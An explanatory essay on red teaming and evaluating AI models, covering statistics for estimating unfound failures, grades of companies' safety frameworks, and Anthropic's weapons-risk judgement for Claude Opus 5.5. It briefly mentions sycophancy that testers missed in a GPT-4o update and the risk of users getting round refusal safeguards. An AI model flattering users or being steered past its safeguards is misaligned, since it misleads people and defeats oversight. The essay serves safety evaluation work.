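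If two testers reacted independently, flags from both would raise the chance of a fault from 5% to 65%. The true figure would be lower, because the testers have used the same model, have probably talked about it and may both just dislike its new style.

The calculation is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If testers feel uneasy about 30% of sound updates, a flagged update has only a 10% chance of being faulty. A developer can learn its own testers' rates only by recording every flag, including false alarms, and following up a sample of updates that nobody flagged. This record would also give testers the feedback they need to improve. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to let qualitative evidence block a launch. That addresses how much weight a flag should carry, but it can't establish these rates.

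The procedure could also fail for social reasons. Testers whose flags delay releases may face pressure to raise fewer, and a manager who wants an update to pass can choose a weak test. Someone outside the product team should therefore choose the test.

### Estimating what nobody has found

None of the five procedures shows when a developer has looked hard enough. The overlap between two separate searches gives a rough answer, as in the comparison of experts and a structured programme proposed earlier. Suppose, once more with invented numbers, that a team of specialists finds 40 distinct failures and a structured programme finds 30, with 12 found by both. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives the estimated total:

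(40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

Together the two teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 failures, which leaves 42 unfound.

With an overlap of only 12, chance has a large effect on the estimate. A common correction for small samples gives a total of 97, with a 95% range of roughly 65 to 129, so the number unfound could be from 7 to 71. The developer would know that the search was unfinished, but not how much was left to find.

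A worse problem arises if both teams miss the same unfamiliar kind of failure. Suppose that another 50 failures appear only after weeks of conversation with one user, and that neither team tests for longer than an hour. Neither team can find these failures, so the three numbers stay the same. The estimate is still 100, but the true total is 150, and 92 failures remain unfound instead of 42. If both teams kept running tests of this length, their lists could become almost identical, and almost no failures would seem to be left. The method therefore estimates only how many failures remain of the kinds the teams could have found.

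The estimate can also be far too high if the organisers tell one team to cover hacking and the other to cover health, because the teams' findings will then overlap very little. Both teams should cover the same topics without sharing notes, and differ as much as possible in background and method. A third team with very different habits, such as one that studies long-term users, could show whether the first two missed the same kinds of problem. If most of what it finds is new to both, the earlier estimate was too low.

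### What companies have promised in writing

Most of these procedures depend on somebody searching without a list, and companies have promised little such searching. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the documents in which 12 companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each company received a score from 0% (no mention) to 100%.

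One group of criteria covers open-ended red teaming. To score well, a company must commit to a pre-release process for finding risks that nobody has yet identified, and describe the time, access and expertise that the testers will have. Internal work counts for 70% of this score and work by outsiders for 30%. Amazon received 10%, which means that it barely acknowledges the idea in its framework. G42 and NVIDIA received 7%, and the other nine companies received 0%.

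The frameworks also don't explain how a discovery would change later tests. NVIDIA scored 10% on the criterion for feeding red-teaming results back into the company's risk models, and every other company scored 0%. Some companies had stronger commitments for the period after release, when users have already been exposed to whatever the company failed to find. Meta scored 63% for monitoring new risks in deployed models, far ahead of the rest.

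These grades cover written commitments, not practice. Microsoft scored 0% on open-ended red teaming, although its red team has described exploring new abilities this way. Anthropic also scored 0%. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but they did not count work outside the frameworks because a company might have stopped doing it. They graded a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so G42's score warrants some caution.

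A written commitment to exploration still matters, because a team short of time can easily drop exploration, whose results nobody can predict, and keep the tests that produce a number. The commitment may also have legal weight. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A developer would not break its framework by skipping exploration that the framework never promised.

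### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of weapons risk shows how one developer uses both expert judgement and structured tests when the stakes are very high. Its safety policy distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological ability. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could replace the specialists whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

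It gives two main reasons. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, across all the evaluations, and it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. The verdict on Opus 5.5 therefore depends heavily on the one for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty".

According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, most of the evidence for that earlier verdict came from red teaming by experts and non-experts. In those exercises, the model did not show strategic judgement, produce expert-level ideas or give technical guidance with the right degree of confidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The review agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but considers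 this evidence too narrow for judging more powerful models.

A small group of experts is more likely to miss a dangerous capability than a large one. If each expert had a 50% chance of noticing that a model could do something dangerous, three working independently would all miss it 12.5% of the time, and ten would all miss it about 0.1% of the time. Experts with similar training would all miss it more often in both cases.

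The structured evidence had a different weakness. In one automated test, the model had to design RNA sequences using at most two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The review estimates that those tokens cost about $50 and that human participants, who had two to three hours, used two to ten times the resources. Models often do better on hard problems with a larger budget, so a low score might reflect the limit rather than the model's ability. The review suggests reporting how the score changes as the budget grows. It also says that Anthropic had added no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026.

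The assessment of Opus 5.5 seems to have relied mostly on earlier expert red teaming for the case that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, and on the full set of evaluations to show whether Opus 5.5 differed enough to reopen that case. This is a reasonable way to use scarce experts, but any mistake about Mythos 5.1 would carry over to Opus 5.5. Small differences can also add up. If each new model were 8% more capable than the last, the sixth successor would be nearly 60% more capable than the original, though no single step looked large. OpenAI's testers may have missed sycophancy in an earlier GPT-4o update for a similar reason. Comparing every new model with one fixed reference model, as well as with its predecessor, would guard against missing gradual change. Changes to the threshold complicate such comparisons, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated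 threshold for novel weapons.

Other tests of Opus 5.5 measured whether the model would help, not how useful its help would be. In long conversations about biological weapons, it behaved better than Claude Opus 5. A model that refuses well may still be dangerous if someone gets round its safeguards, so Anthropic needs both kinds of test.

Outsiders contributed less to the weapons verdict than to some others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR, which evaluates AI models, among the organisations that tested the model before release. The system card's summary cites outside findings to support its verdict on AI research ability, but none to support its verdict on weapons. The review of Mythos 5.1 had criticised the same gap and proposed that an independent group see all the non-public data behind the decision, question Anthropic and publish its own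 conclusion, as SecureBio had done for one of the company's risk reports.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards that it had applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Because those protections do not depend on the model having crossed the higher threshold, a wrong judgement about whether it has would do less harm.
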